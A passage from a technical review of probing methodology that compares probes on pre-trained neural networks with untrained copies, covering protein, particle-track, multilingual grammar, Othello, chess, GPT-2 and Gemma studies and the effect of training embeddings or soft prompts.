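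Codelength is sometimes less sensitive than F1. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) reports codelengths for versions of CoVe, a network trained on translation, whose own losses ranged from 1.9 to 2.5. Their codelengths for types of phrase were indistinguishable across that range, while their F1 scores were indistinguishable only across a narrower one.

### Learning curves for both arms

It is best to publish the full learning curve for each arm, because any single total leaves out part of the comparison. Researchers can train the probes on, say, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the labels, with the same subsets in both arms and one fixed test set. At the smaller sizes they need to draw several subsets, because one small sample may be unusual. They also need to retune the probe at every size, since a penalty that suits 500 sentences may be too strong for 50,000.

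Plotting both accuracy and loss in bits against training-set size lets readers work out the gap at any size, an approximate codelength, or the number of labels each arm needs to reach a chosen score. Whitney and colleagues recommend the last measure, which they call sample complexity. In their ELMo experiment, the first LSTM layer reached the target loss with about 238,000 examples and the second with about 475,000. The embedding layer did not reach it even with all the data, so the size of the full dataset is only a lower bound on its sample complexity.

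If the gap is still shrinking at the largest training set size, the study supports the claim that pre-training reduces the number of labels a probe needs, but not the claim that the untrained copy would still score lower with more labels. Adding labels could show whether the gap closes, and *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how to use a small pilot study to estimate how many are needed to distinguish two probing set-ups. A gap that levels off well above zero, with a well-tuned probe, is better evidence that pre-training made the property easier for that kind of probe to extract.

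## Tasks on which training adds much, little or nothing

The gap in probe scores between a trained network and its untrained copy varies widely by task. Training barely raised SynFlowNet's score on drug-likeness, and some pre-trained EEG models scored lower than their untrained copies on sleep staging. In a chess network, the gap reached 77 points of accuracy.

The gap between the trained and untrained networks may depend on how much computation it takes to get from the input to the label. Some labels follow from a word's identity or a simple feature of a signal, which random layers tend to preserve. Others require combining many parts of the input in a way that a network has to learn, and these should produce larger gaps. The evidence mostly supports this explanation, but several results don't fit.

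### Proteins and particle tracks

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and changing one or two of them can alter its function. Lu, Lu and Moses (2021), in *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function*, compared three networks pre-trained on millions of protein sequences with their untrained copies. The largest, ProtBert, has 420 million weights, and its pre-training took 23.5 days on 1,024 GPUs. The researchers averaged each network's vectors over the positions in the protein, then used linear regression to predict a measured property, such as the brightness of a fluorescent protein. The untrained copies could do about as well as the pre-trained networks on six datasets of protein variants and on two splits of a green fluorescent protein dataset.

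On harder tests with the fluorescent proteins, a raw-input baseline beat all three pre-trained networks. It represents each amino acid as 20 zeros and a single 1, whose position shows which amino acid it is. Linear regression can then learn a separate effect for each mutation and add the effects up. The baseline did best even when some mutations were at positions that never varied in the training set, and when several were close enough to affect one another.

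Most of these datasets contain variants of a single protein, so the label depends mainly on which few amino acids changed, and a probe can get that directly from the input. Averaging the vectors across positions may also have hidden some of what pre-training contributed. One mutation among more than 200 amino acids barely changes the average, which doesn't show where the mutation is. Lu and colleagues suggest other ways of combining the positions, such as joining their vectors end to end.

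The raw-input baseline is also much wider than the networks' vectors, with about 5,000 numbers for a fluorescent protein compared with ProtBert's 1,024. Wider random vectors generally scored higher in this study too, but architecture mattered as well. An untrained copy of CPCProt, a convolutional network that produces 512 numbers, beat a plain random network that produces 1,024.

Random layers did similarly well on particle tracks. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) used data from time projection chambers, gas-filled detectors that record a charged particle's track as a set of points, each with three coordinates and a charge. They tested ResNet, a convolutional network that combines neighbouring points, and PointNet, which processes every point separately and then takes the maximum of each output over all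 the points. They trained each network on a simple two-label task, froze it and fitted probes for other tasks.

The probes' score was macro-F1, which averages F1 over the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. In all 16 combinations of architecture, training task and probing task, macro-F1 rose more between the majority-class baseline and a linear probe on an untrained network than between the untrained network and the trained one. In one task, which was to distinguish alpha particles and protons of two different energies, the baseline scored 0.235, the untrained PointNet 0.998 and the trained one 0.9999. Physicists had assigned these labels from each particle's range and energy, which are fairly simple properties of the points and their charges.

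Two things weaken the result of 16 out of 16. It relies on only eight untrained scores, because Wheeler and colleagues compared each of them with networks trained on two different tasks. Macro-F1 also scores the modal classifier below random guessing. When the task was to tell events with three tracks from events with four, the modal classifier scored 0.34, whereas tossing a coin would score about 0.50. The probe on the untrained ResNet scored 0.51, which is 0.17 above the modal classifier but about the same as a coin toss. Measured by accuracy, the untrained ResNet added 0.3 points on this task and training added 11 or 12, so the pattern holds in 14 of the 16 combinations.

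These networks also learned from labelled events, and fairly few of them (2,458 for one training task and 34,579 for the other), so the results don't show how much pre-training without labels on a large archive of detector data would add.

### Grammar in 42 languages

Training made a much bigger difference when Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, probed two transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, that had been pre-trained on about 100 languages. Their 247 tasks each concern one grammatical property in one language, such as the tense of English verbs or the case of Hungarian nouns. Each task had 2,000 training sentences, and no target word appeared in both the training and test sets. These are the averages over all the tasks:

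| Accuracy, % | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| All weights random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Pre-trained | 90.4 | 91.8 |

Pre-training added 23.4 points for mBERT and 21.7 for XLM-RoBERTa. In each model, about 17 of those points came from training the layers above the embeddings.

Acs and colleagues found that hiding the neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence changed the random models' accuracy by less than a point. They concluded, as Zhang and Bowman had for LSTMs, that probes on random models rely on word identity. But none of the test words appeared in the probes' training data, so the probes can't have memorised whole words and probably learned word endings instead. Both models split the target words into about three pieces on average, and the probes nearly always used the vector for the last one.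 If a probe has learned that a final "ed" usually marks the past tense, it can apply this to a new verb, even if the vector for "ed" is random.

Because of this reliance on word identity, Acs and colleagues used a small LSTM as their main baseline instead of random models. The LSTM reads the sentence letter by letter and learns only from the probe's training data. It averaged 85.0%, 5.4 points below mBERT. Most of what the probes extract from mBERT can therefore also be learned from spelling with 2,000 examples, though not from random vectors for pieces of words.

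### Othello boards and chess moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times in a game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then probed it for whether each tile was black, white or empty.

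A nonlinear probe predicting whether each tile on an Othello board was empty, black or white reached 98.3% accuracy on the trained network's best layer and 74.6% on the untrained network's best layer. Always answering "empty" would be right 53% of the time. The untrained network beats that baseline because the list of moves shows directly which tiles the players have filled. Working out a disc's colour is harder because it requires keeping track of the flips, and only the trained network made the colours easy for the probe to read.

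A linear probe reached 79.6% accuracy on the trained network and 73.3% on the untrained one, which would have made training look much less important. Li and colleagues concluded that the network doesn't represent the board in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it does if the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. With these labels, a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6%.

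The colours are hard for a linear probe to read because the two players alternate. A tile that is "mine" is black when black is about to move and white when white is. The four combinations of mine or yours with black's turn or white's turn form a square in which opposite corners share a colour. As with the four corners earlier, no linear probe on those two coordinates can separate the colours.

Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34% to 37% for a linear probe on a random network, but subtracting this from the trained network's 99.6% would exaggerate the gap. The random network's score is close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels and far below the 61.8% from always choosing the most common state for each tile at that point in the game. A properly fitted probe should do better, as Li and colleagues' did. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later extended the finding to larger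 models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

The chess network has the largest gap. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. This network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move from the current position without an external search. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't.

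In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The probe had to predict where the third move lands, given the activations for each square and the square where the first move lands. It was right 92% of the time on the trained network and 15% of the time on an untrained copy. Guessing a square at random would be right 1.6% of the time.

Testing only on puzzles that the trained network solves biases the comparison in its favour. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the experiment on 8,648 puzzles for which a middle layer favoured the right solution but the final output did not. The probe still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on untrained copies also did worse on these puzzles, which may simply be harder. A large gap between the trained and untrained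 networks therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained network's final choice follows the move that a probe can decode.

### When the difference depends on depth

An average over layers can understate what training did. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether a probe can detect memorised text from a model's activations. Their experiment with an untrained copy used Pythia-70M and seven passages that the trained model reproduces well, such as the opening of a common software licence. They wrote two paraphrases of each passage in a similar style, which the model had not memorised.

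The researchers fitted a linear probe to distinguish six of the passages from their first paraphrases, then tested it on the seventh, and repeated this with each passage held out in turn. They also ran the same test between the first and second paraphrases, to measure how easily a probe can separate any two similar texts. Their "gap" is

accuracy on passage against paraphrase − accuracy on paraphrase against paraphrase

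The "memorisation margin" compares two tasks on the same network, not a pre-trained network with an untrained one. Averaged over the layers, the margin was +0.323 in the trained model and +0.188 in the untrained copy. Training therefore raised it by 0.135, and the untrained copy already had almost three-fifths of the trained model's margin.

An untrained network has memorised nothing, so its margin most likely comes from the wording. For example, the licence grants permission, while both of its paraphrases refuse it. If the other paraphrases also differ from their originals in some consistent way, a probe can learn the difference. Comparing one paraphrase with another would not correct for this.

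The difference between the two networks is much clearer when they are compared layer by layer. In the untrained copy, the margin was +0.327 after the first layer and fell to −0.042 after the sixth and last. In the trained model, it reached +0.643 after the fourth layer and was still +0.241 after the sixth. Training raised the margin at the last layer by 0.283, about twice the average increase. Rupa and Andy rely on these deeper layers for their claims about memorisation.

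The exact shape of these curves is uncertain because the study used only one untrained copy and seven passages. When the researchers included an eighth passage, the trained model's peak moved from the fourth layer to the sixth. The contrast in the last layers is probably more reliable than the position of the peak.

### How well the rule holds

The studies use different scales, but those that report accuracy can be compared by how much of the trained network's lead over guessing the untrained copy already has:

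share = (untrained − guessing) / (trained − guessing)

The particle results below are for linear probes and networks trained on data from the same detector.

| Target | Guessing, % | Untrained, % | Trained, % | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle type and energy, PointNet | 54.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 | Over 99% |
| Three or four tracks, PointNet | 51.7 | 87.2 | 89.9 | 93% |
| Particle type and energy, ResNet | 54.3 | 91.1 | 97.8 | 85% |
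| Othello board, linear probe | 53.0 | 73.3 | 79.6 | 76% |
| Grammar in 42 languages, mBERT | 41.0 | 67.0 | 90.4 | 53% |
| Othello board, nonlinear probe | 53.0 | 74.6 | 98.3 | 48% |
| Third chess move | 1.6 | 15 | 92 | 15% |
| Three or four tracks, ResNet | 51.7 | 52.1 | 62.7 | 3% |

The rule correctly puts particle energies near the top and chess near the bottom. But telling three tracks from four falls near either end depending on the network, even with the same events and the same kind of probe. Counting tracks seems to require combining many points, yet a probe can easily read the answer from an untrained PointNet, though not from an untrained ResNet. The share therefore depends on the architecture as well as the target. Perhaps events with more tracks spread further across the detector, and PointNet's maximum over all the points would reflect that spread.

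The figure for the Othello board rises from 48% to 76% when the probe changes. The target requires the same amount of composition with either probe, but a linear probe can't read colours in the form the trained network stores them.

Pre-training added more than 20 points on grammar, although the rule predicts a small gap because word endings are close to word identity. The shortage of labels and the new words in the test set probably explain much of the gain. Zhang and Bowman's language model also outperformed their untrained networks by much more when the probe had few labels.

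Conneau and colleagues' replaced-word task is another exception. Noticing that a word doesn't belong in its sentence seems to require composition, but training an LSTM on translation made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy.

The gap in probe performance between the trained network and its untrained copy is large when both the probe can't learn the label from random features with the examples it has and training has made the label available in a form the probe can read. A probe on the untrained copy will probably fail if the label requires composition, but the trained network may not have learned the label either, so the gap may still be small.

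In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the probing of the chess network Leela to the fifth and seventh moves. Predicting the seventh move should take the most composition, but the probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on a randomly initialised one. Replacing the activations on that move's square with those from an altered position also had only a small effect on the network's preference for the correct first move. Cruz concludes that seven moves is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

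## When the embeddings or input layer are trained with the probe

Most of the studies described so far trained only the probe. Others also train the embedding layer, or a new input layer that turns non-text data, such as image patches, into vectors the network accepts. A high score can then come from the trained embeddings or input layer, as well as from the network or the probe.

The whole system computes g(f(e(x))), where x is the raw input, e is the input map, f is the network and g is the probe, which in this setting is often called the readout. Only f is frozen. If θ again stands for the frozen weights, the score becomes

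S(θ) = test performance of g(f(e(x))), with the e and g that together best fit the training data

An ordinary probing study keeps e fixed and fits only g. Fitting e as well can't worsen the best possible fit to the training data, because training could leave e unchanged. It often raises test scores in both arms too. Each arm needs its own e for the same reason it needs its own probe.

Training e also changes what the score means, because f(e(x)) is no longer the representation that the network produced before the study. A large gap still shows that the pre-trained layers are more useful than random ones to a system trained around them, but not that the network already represented the property when it processed ordinary text.

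### Storing labels and steering the network

An embedding layer for 30,000 words at width 768 has 23,040,000 parameters. A linear probe for 17 part-of-speech tags has 13,073 parameters at the same width. Training the embeddings along with the probe therefore multiplies the number of trained parameters by more than 1,700.

With this many trainable parameters, the embedding table can easily memorise tags. Each word has its own row of 768 numbers, which training can use to record the word's usual tag. In a transformer, the residual connections carry this information to the last layer, where the probe can recover it even if the layers in between are random. The table could store the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task just as easily. Testing on words that were not in the probe's training data prevents memorised tags from raising the score, as it does when the embeddings are fixed.

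Trained inputs can also make frozen layers compute something new. Suppose that a frozen unit with random weights outputs

z = max(0, 0.7u + 0.4v + 0.2)

and that a linear readout receives u, v and z. The task is again to separate the corners of a square, with coordinates x and y, where opposite corners share a label. With a fixed input of u = x and v = y, the sum 0.7u + 0.4v + 0.2 is positive at every corner. The ReLU then changes nothing, and the readout fails. A trained input map can instead set

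u = (x + y − 1.2) / 0.7 and v = 0

which turns the unit's output into max(0, x + y − 1). This is the coordinate that made the corners separable earlier, and the unit's own weights haven't changed.

Gradient descent finds such a map by calculating how small changes in u and v would affect the loss, which depends on the frozen weights. A different random unit would need a different map.

### Arithmetic in a random transformer

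In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) built decoder-only transformers with two layers of random weights and a width of 1,024. They trained only the token embeddings, the positional embeddings (vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence) and the output layer.

One of their tasks was modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers from 0 to 198 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 199. There are 39,601 possible pairs, of which 95% served for training and the rest for testing. In the other tasks, the network had to find the value that went with a given marker earlier in the sequence, add two ten-digit numbers, or decide whether a string of parentheses was balanced. These are the median test scores over ten random restarts:

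| Accuracy, % | Output layer only | All embeddings only | Token embeddings and output layer | All embeddings and output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4 | 1.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding a value | 17.7 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3 | 100 | 48.5 | 100 |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When only the output layer was trained, the network memorised 47.9% of the modular additions in its training set but did not learn to add. Its test score was 0.4%, no better than guessing. When the embeddings were also trained, it correctly answered every test pair, none of which had appeared in training.

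Zhong and Andreas found that the trained embeddings arrange the numbers in circles, which helps explain how the network does modular addition. If each number a sits at an angle of a/199 of a full turn, then adding two angles and ignoring complete turns gives the angle of the right answer. Fully trained transformers often learn modular addition in a similar way, but here the layers that combine the two numbers were random, and training only set the positions of the numbers.

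Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection. A wide random network computes different things along different directions of its input, and training can place the embeddings in a few directions where the network happens to compute something close to what the task needs. On modular addition, ten directions out of 1,024 held 72.9% of the variation in the random transformer's trained embeddings, compared with 42.0% in a fully trained transformer. After the first layer, the figures were 63.6% and 21.5%.

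A narrow network has fewer directions available. At width 16, the random transformer scored 1.3% on modular addition even with its embeddings and output layer trained, while a fully trained transformer of the same width scored 97.2%. Width therefore matters even more for the untrained copy when the input is trained, and a result from a small random network may be weak evidence about a large one.

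Steering also seems to depend on attention that responds to its input. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze a transformer's query and key weights at random values and trained the rest. These weights determine how much each position draws on the others. The network scored 97.0% at finding a value in a list, while a version whose random attention pattern was the same for every input scored 11.2%. Training the embeddings can change the attention pattern only in the first network. The evidence is indirect, because Dong and colleagues also trained the MLPs, which Zhong and Andreas had left random.

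Random layers with trained embeddings do badly when a task requires storing many unrelated facts about combinations of tokens. Zhong and Andreas gave each of 262,144 pairs of numbers a random answer from 512 possibilities, and trained transformers of width 128 to reproduce the answers. The fully trained transformer got 80.54% right, and the one with random layers got 4.53%. The second had fewer trained parameters, and it also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. Its embedding layer had a row for every number but not for every pair, so it couldn't record the answers directly. The risk of memorising labels is therefore greatest when a label depends mostly on a single token, as part-of-speech labels do.

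Zhong and Andreas also trained the embeddings of a random transformer to copy the outputs of a second, smaller random transformer. The error rose sharply as the smaller transformer's width increased from 12 to 32. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 predicted the next word about as well as a fully trained one of width 32, although the random one had roughly 14 times as many trained parameters. Its sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense together.

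Prompts, like trained embeddings, can steer a random transformer. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a standard statistical estimator.

### Images, bits and proteins in GPT-2

A pre-trained language model can't take in images until researchers give it a new input layer. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, a different group from the Lu and colleagues who studied proteins, used this approach to test whether language training helps with other kinds of data. They froze the attention layers and MLPs of GPT-2 and trained four other parts. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the numbers of trained parameters were:

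- output layer: 768 × 10 = 7,680
- input layer: 16 × 768 + 768 = 13,056
- layer-norm scales and shifts: 4 × 768 × 12 = 36,864
- positional embeddings: 64 × 768 = 49,152

The trained parameters total 106,752. (The paper misprints the last two products.) This is less than 0.1% of the network, but about 14 times the size of the output layer, the only part an ordinary linear probe would train. The network between the input and output layers was not completely frozen, because the trained scales and shifts adjust every vector entry after each layer normalisation.

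Lu and colleagues compared the pre-trained network with two copies. One had ordinary random weights, and the other, the "statistics only" copy, had random weights with the same mean and standard deviation as each trained layer. They trained the same four parts in all three networks.

| Accuracy, % | Pre-trained | Statistics only | Ordinary random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a partly hidden bit string | 100 | 100 | 75.8 |
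| XOR of two bit strings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps (nested operations on digits) | 38.4 | 37.4 | 34.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2 | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, one pixel at a time | 38.6 | 33.1 | 36.1 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 11.0 | 9.3 |

The pre-trained network beat the ordinary random one on every task except XOR, which both solved. Matching the random weights' size to that of the trained weights closed the whole gap on bit recall and 5.5 points of the 6.3-point gap on MNIST, but lowered the score on both versions of CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues concluded that a better choice of random weights could not replace pre-training.

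Even a real gap doesn't necessarily come from anything specific to language. Lu and colleagues pre-trained a network only to recall bit strings, and it scored 97.8% on MNIST, almost the same as the language model.

The random network's 91.7% on MNIST matches the roughly 92% that a linear classifier gets from the raw pixels. Taken at face value, this means that 12 random layers with a trained input layer did no better than the linear classifier alone.

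### Which trained parts raise the score

Lu and colleagues also trained the parts in different combinations. The left-hand figure in each cell is for the pre-trained network and the right-hand one for the random network:

| Trained parts | MNIST, % | CIFAR-10, % | ListOps, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 23 / 25 | 25 / 20 | 15 / 17 |
| Output and input layers | 85 / 28 | 53 / 24 | 17 / 17 |
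| Output layer and positional embeddings | 93 / 34 | 38 / 21 | 35 / 18 |
| Output layer and layer norm | 96 / 83 | 54 / 46 | 36 / 35 |
| All four | 98 / 92 | 68 / 62 | 38 / 37 |

On MNIST, the gap between the pre-trained and random networks was −2 points when only the output layer was trained, 57 when the input layer was trained too, and 6 when all four parts were trained. Training the input layer improved the random network's score little. Training the layer-norm parameters improved it far more, by 58 points on MNIST and 18 on ListOps.

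Layer-norm parameters can do this because they act at every layer, where they can strengthen random features that help with the task and suppress others. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves that training only the normalisation parameters of a sufficiently large random ReLU network can reproduce any given smaller network exactly. The theorem concerns fully connected networks rather than transformers, but it shows why training a small number of parameters inside a random network can have a large effect.

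The benefit of pre-training also depends on depth. When Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer and layer norm on ListOps, the pre-trained network beat the random one by 20 points with two layers (36% against 16%), but by only 3 with six (38% against 35%). A random network can mix the tokens well enough for this task, but it needs more layers to do so.

The scores in the paper's different tables don't always come from the same set-up. On ListOps, training all four parts instead of only the output layer raises the random network's score from 17% to 34.3% in the main comparison, but to 37% in the combination experiments. The pre-trained network's scores differ more. With only the output layer trained, it scores 15% in the combination experiments and about 33% in two others. In at least one of those two, the researchers calculated each example's activations once, without dropout, and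 fitted the output layer to the stored values. This made each pass through the data at least 500 times faster, so the layer could train for much longer. The random network scored 17% either way, so with an ordinary linear probe on ListOps, the pre-trained network scores either 2 points lower or 16 points higher than the random one, depending on the table.

### What changed after tuning

Lu and colleagues used a single learning rate of 0.001 for every task except protein folds. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They ran three seeds for each setting and used validation data to choose the best rate and the stopping point.

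They also found two faults in how the original code prepared ListOps. The expressions were 500 to 2,000 tokens long, but the code cut them off at 512. It also dropped every closing bracket. Without closing brackets, [MAX 2 [MIN 3 4] 9], which equals 9, looks the same as [MAX 2 [MIN 3 4 9]], which equals 3. Both arms had faced the same faulty task, so the comparison wasn't biased in an obvious way, but no network could have learned to solve the long expressions. Rothermel and colleagues corrected both faults and obtained these results:

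| Accuracy, % | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pre-trained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained, from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained, from pre-trained weights | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |
| Gap between the frozen networks | 7.2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| The same gap in the original study | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

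The original study found that a frozen pre-trained network did about as well as one with all its weights trained, and sometimes much better. On pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10, for example, the frozen network scored 38.6% and the fully trained one 21.0%. After tuning, the fully trained network did better, scoring 67.8% to the frozen network's 54.7%. The original learning rate was just below the point at which the fully trained networks' scores collapsed.

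The pre-trained network still beat the random one when both were frozen, including on ListOps, where it scored 46.1% against 38.9%. But the smallest of the four original gaps became the largest, and the MNIST gap almost disappeared. The random network's MNIST score rose from 91.7% to 98.0%, well above the linear classifier on pixels, so its earlier failure to beat that classifier came from how the researchers trained it, not from a limit of random layers.

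Rothermel and colleagues also reported training scores, which help show whether a fitted input has memorised its examples. On ListOps, the frozen random network scored 39.7% on its training data and 39.2% on the test data at the end of training, so memorisation contributed very little. The frozen pre-trained network scored 52.2% on the training data and 46.4% on the test data.

When all the weights were trained, pre-training made no clear difference on ListOps or CIFAR-10. Studies of time-series forecasting also disagree. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) reports that a language model trained from random weights did better than one trained from pre-trained weights. Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, found a lasting advantage for pre-trained weights with a different model and training set. Neither result measures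 what frozen layers contribute, because training could overwrite the starting weights in both studies.

### A random control for Gemma

A more recent study applies the same idea to a much larger language model. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, took six consecutive layers from Gemma 4 31B, froze them and trained an interface around them. The tasks included copying a string of bits, adding binary numbers and applying Rule 90, which replaces each bit with the XOR of its two neighbours. The random control was a frozen six-layer transformer with weights drawn as in GPT-2. These are the shares of bits that each system got wrong at length 30, where guessing gives 0.5:

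| Error per bit | Copying | Addition | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma layers | 0.181 | 0.209 | 0.252 |
| Random control, first seed | 0.283 | 0.380 | 0.474 |
| Random control, second seed | 0.308 | 0.379 | 0.493 |

The Gemma layers made fewer errors on all three tasks. On Rule 90, the random control hardly improved on guessing.

The control has the same number of layers as the Gemma model's frozen part, with the same width (5,376) and number of attention heads (32), but it isn't an untrained copy. Its layers are built differently, so it has about 2.08 billion frozen parameters, compared with about 2.93 billion in the Gemma layers. The gap in error therefore reflects both pre-training and the difference in architecture.

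Bektursun avoided simply redrawing Gemma's weights because the untrained copy might then do badly because of how Gemma calculates attention, not because it lacks training. A transformer calculates its attention scores as sums of products and usually divides them by the square root of the number of terms. Gemma omits this division. Its trained weights work well without it, but random weights make the scores so large that each position draws almost entirely on one other position.

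Yet the redrawn Gemma did better than its replacement on the shorter Rule 90 sequences. At length 10, its error was 0.278, compared with 0.422 and 0.462 for the replacement's two seeds, and it was also lower at length 20. Perhaps drawing on a single position suits a task in which each output depends on two particular bits. The replacement made the gap larger at these lengths, so it can't be assumed to be the stricter control. It is better to report both, as Bektursun does for this task.

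Bektursun also replaced the frozen layers with an identity function, which passes its input on unchanged. The error at length 10 was then 0.484, so the trained interface could do almost nothing on its own. This control is especially useful when the input layer is trained, because it shows how much of the score the trained parts can produce without a network between them.

The gap also varied widely between two simulated robot tasks, each using a single frozen Gemma layer. On a task with cubes, the pre-trained layer succeeded 60.2% of the time and a random copy 0.9%. That 59-point gap is very uncertain because two of the three pre-trained runs peaked at 96% and 88%, while the third collapsed to zero. On the other task, the pre-trained layer succeeded 97.3% of the time and the random copy 86.9%, a gap of about 10 points.

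### The two-by-two design

Researchers can separate the effect of training the input from the effect of pre-training by running all four combinations of a pre-trained or random network with a fixed or trained input. The output layer is trained in every case. Lu and colleagues' combination experiments already contain the four scores for MNIST:

| MNIST accuracy, % | Fixed input layer | Trained input layer | Gain from training the input |
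|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | 23 | 85 | 62 |
| Random network | 25 | 28 | 3 |
| **Gap** | **−2** | **57** | |

If training the input added the same number of points to both networks, the gap would be the same in both columns. The difference between the two gaps is the interaction:

interaction = gap with a trained input − gap with a fixed input

Here the gap grows from −2 to 57 points, an increase of 59. On CIFAR-10 the gap grows from 5 to 29 points, an increase of 24. On CIFAR-10 by pixel the gap is 6 points with either input, so there is no increase.

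We can't give a single figure for how much of the 85% came from pre-training because the interaction is so large, just as we couldn't divide a score between embeddings and later layers in only one way. Pre-training appears to lower the score by 2 points if its effect is counted before that of training the input, and to raise it by 57 if counted after.

The gap's share of the score also varies. With the input and output layers trained, the gap on MNIST is 57 of the pre-trained network's 85 points, or about two-thirds. With the layer norm and positional embeddings trained as well, it is 6 of 98 points, and after Rothermel and colleagues' tuning it is 0.5 of 98.5. A researcher therefore can't apply the share from one study to the score in another that trained different parts.

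Training the embeddings can also shrink a pre-trained network's lead over a random one. Zhong and Andreas's random transformer rose from 0.4% to 100% accuracy on modular addition once its embeddings were trained. They didn't test a frozen pre-trained network, but one that did well with fixed embeddings would have had a large lead over the random network, which would have disappeared once both reached 100%.

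One cause of the interaction is that pre-trained layers have adapted to a particular kind of input. A randomly initialised input layer gives them vectors unlike those they received in pre-training, and they can then perform worse than random layers. Riachi and colleagues saw this when they gave T5, a pre-trained language model, new input layers for time series. With two of the three input formats, the pre-trained model began with a higher error than the random one. After training on a million time-series tokens, it had the lower error with all three. The rest of the model was training too, so the new input layers probably explain only part of this change.

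An experiment that trained no input layer shows how much the contribution of pre-training can depend on the input data. For *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), Roger, Legate and colleagues passed 1,920 text passages through Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They fitted a linear map that turned each passage's activations into a curve, and matched each curve to the most similar of 10,000 real time series. The curves from the pre-trained model matched 686 different series, and those from a random copy matched 54. When they replaced the text with random tokens, the pre-trained model's curves matched only 4. Pre-training therefore added 632 matches with text and at most 4 with random tokens.

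The two networks can also differ in how quickly their input maps train. In the same study, Roger and colleagues trained only the input embeddings and output layer of Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, and the pre-trained network learned faster and reached a lower error than the random one. They also found that different training examples would change the weights in similar ways from the first step in the pre-trained network, but not until somewhere between steps 64 and 256 in the random one, whose error began to fall only after that. A short training run would therefore leave the random network with a poorly fitted input map and exaggerate the gap between the two networks.

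For this reason, each of the four combinations needs its own learning-rate search and enough training steps for its score to level off. Researchers also need to specify which input layer they used when it was fixed. For images, it is usually a random map, which puts the pre-trained layers at a disadvantage. For text, it can be the network's own trained embedding layer, which gives the pre-trained layers the input they adapted to. The random network can then use either the same embeddings or redrawn ones, depending on which untrained copy suits the claim.

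## When prompts or other input vectors are optimised

Some studies leave the embedding table alone and train only a few extra vectors, called a continuous or soft prompt, which they place beside the input of a frozen network. The words of an ordinary prompt enter the network as rows of the embedding table, but these vectors need not match any word, so gradient descent can give them whatever values make the right answers most probable. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, found that for language models with billions of weights, training such a prompt worked as well as training every weight.

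Soft prompts can take in information from any number of labelled examples. Lester and colleagues count this as a strength, but it is a weakness in a probing study, because a right answer may come from the examples and not from the network. Fitting a prompt can still look like a way of retrieving only what the network already contains, because a prompt has so few trained numbers. Five vectors of width 768 have 3,840, far fewer than a linear probe for part-of-speech tags at that width, and fewer still than an embedding table. The title of *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of networks that handle both images and text, expresses this view.

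The way attention works makes some things easy for a prompt and others hard. Suppose that, without a prompt, attention gives some position the vector z, a weighted average of the vectors it draws on. Adding a prompt changes this to

(1 − λ)z + λp

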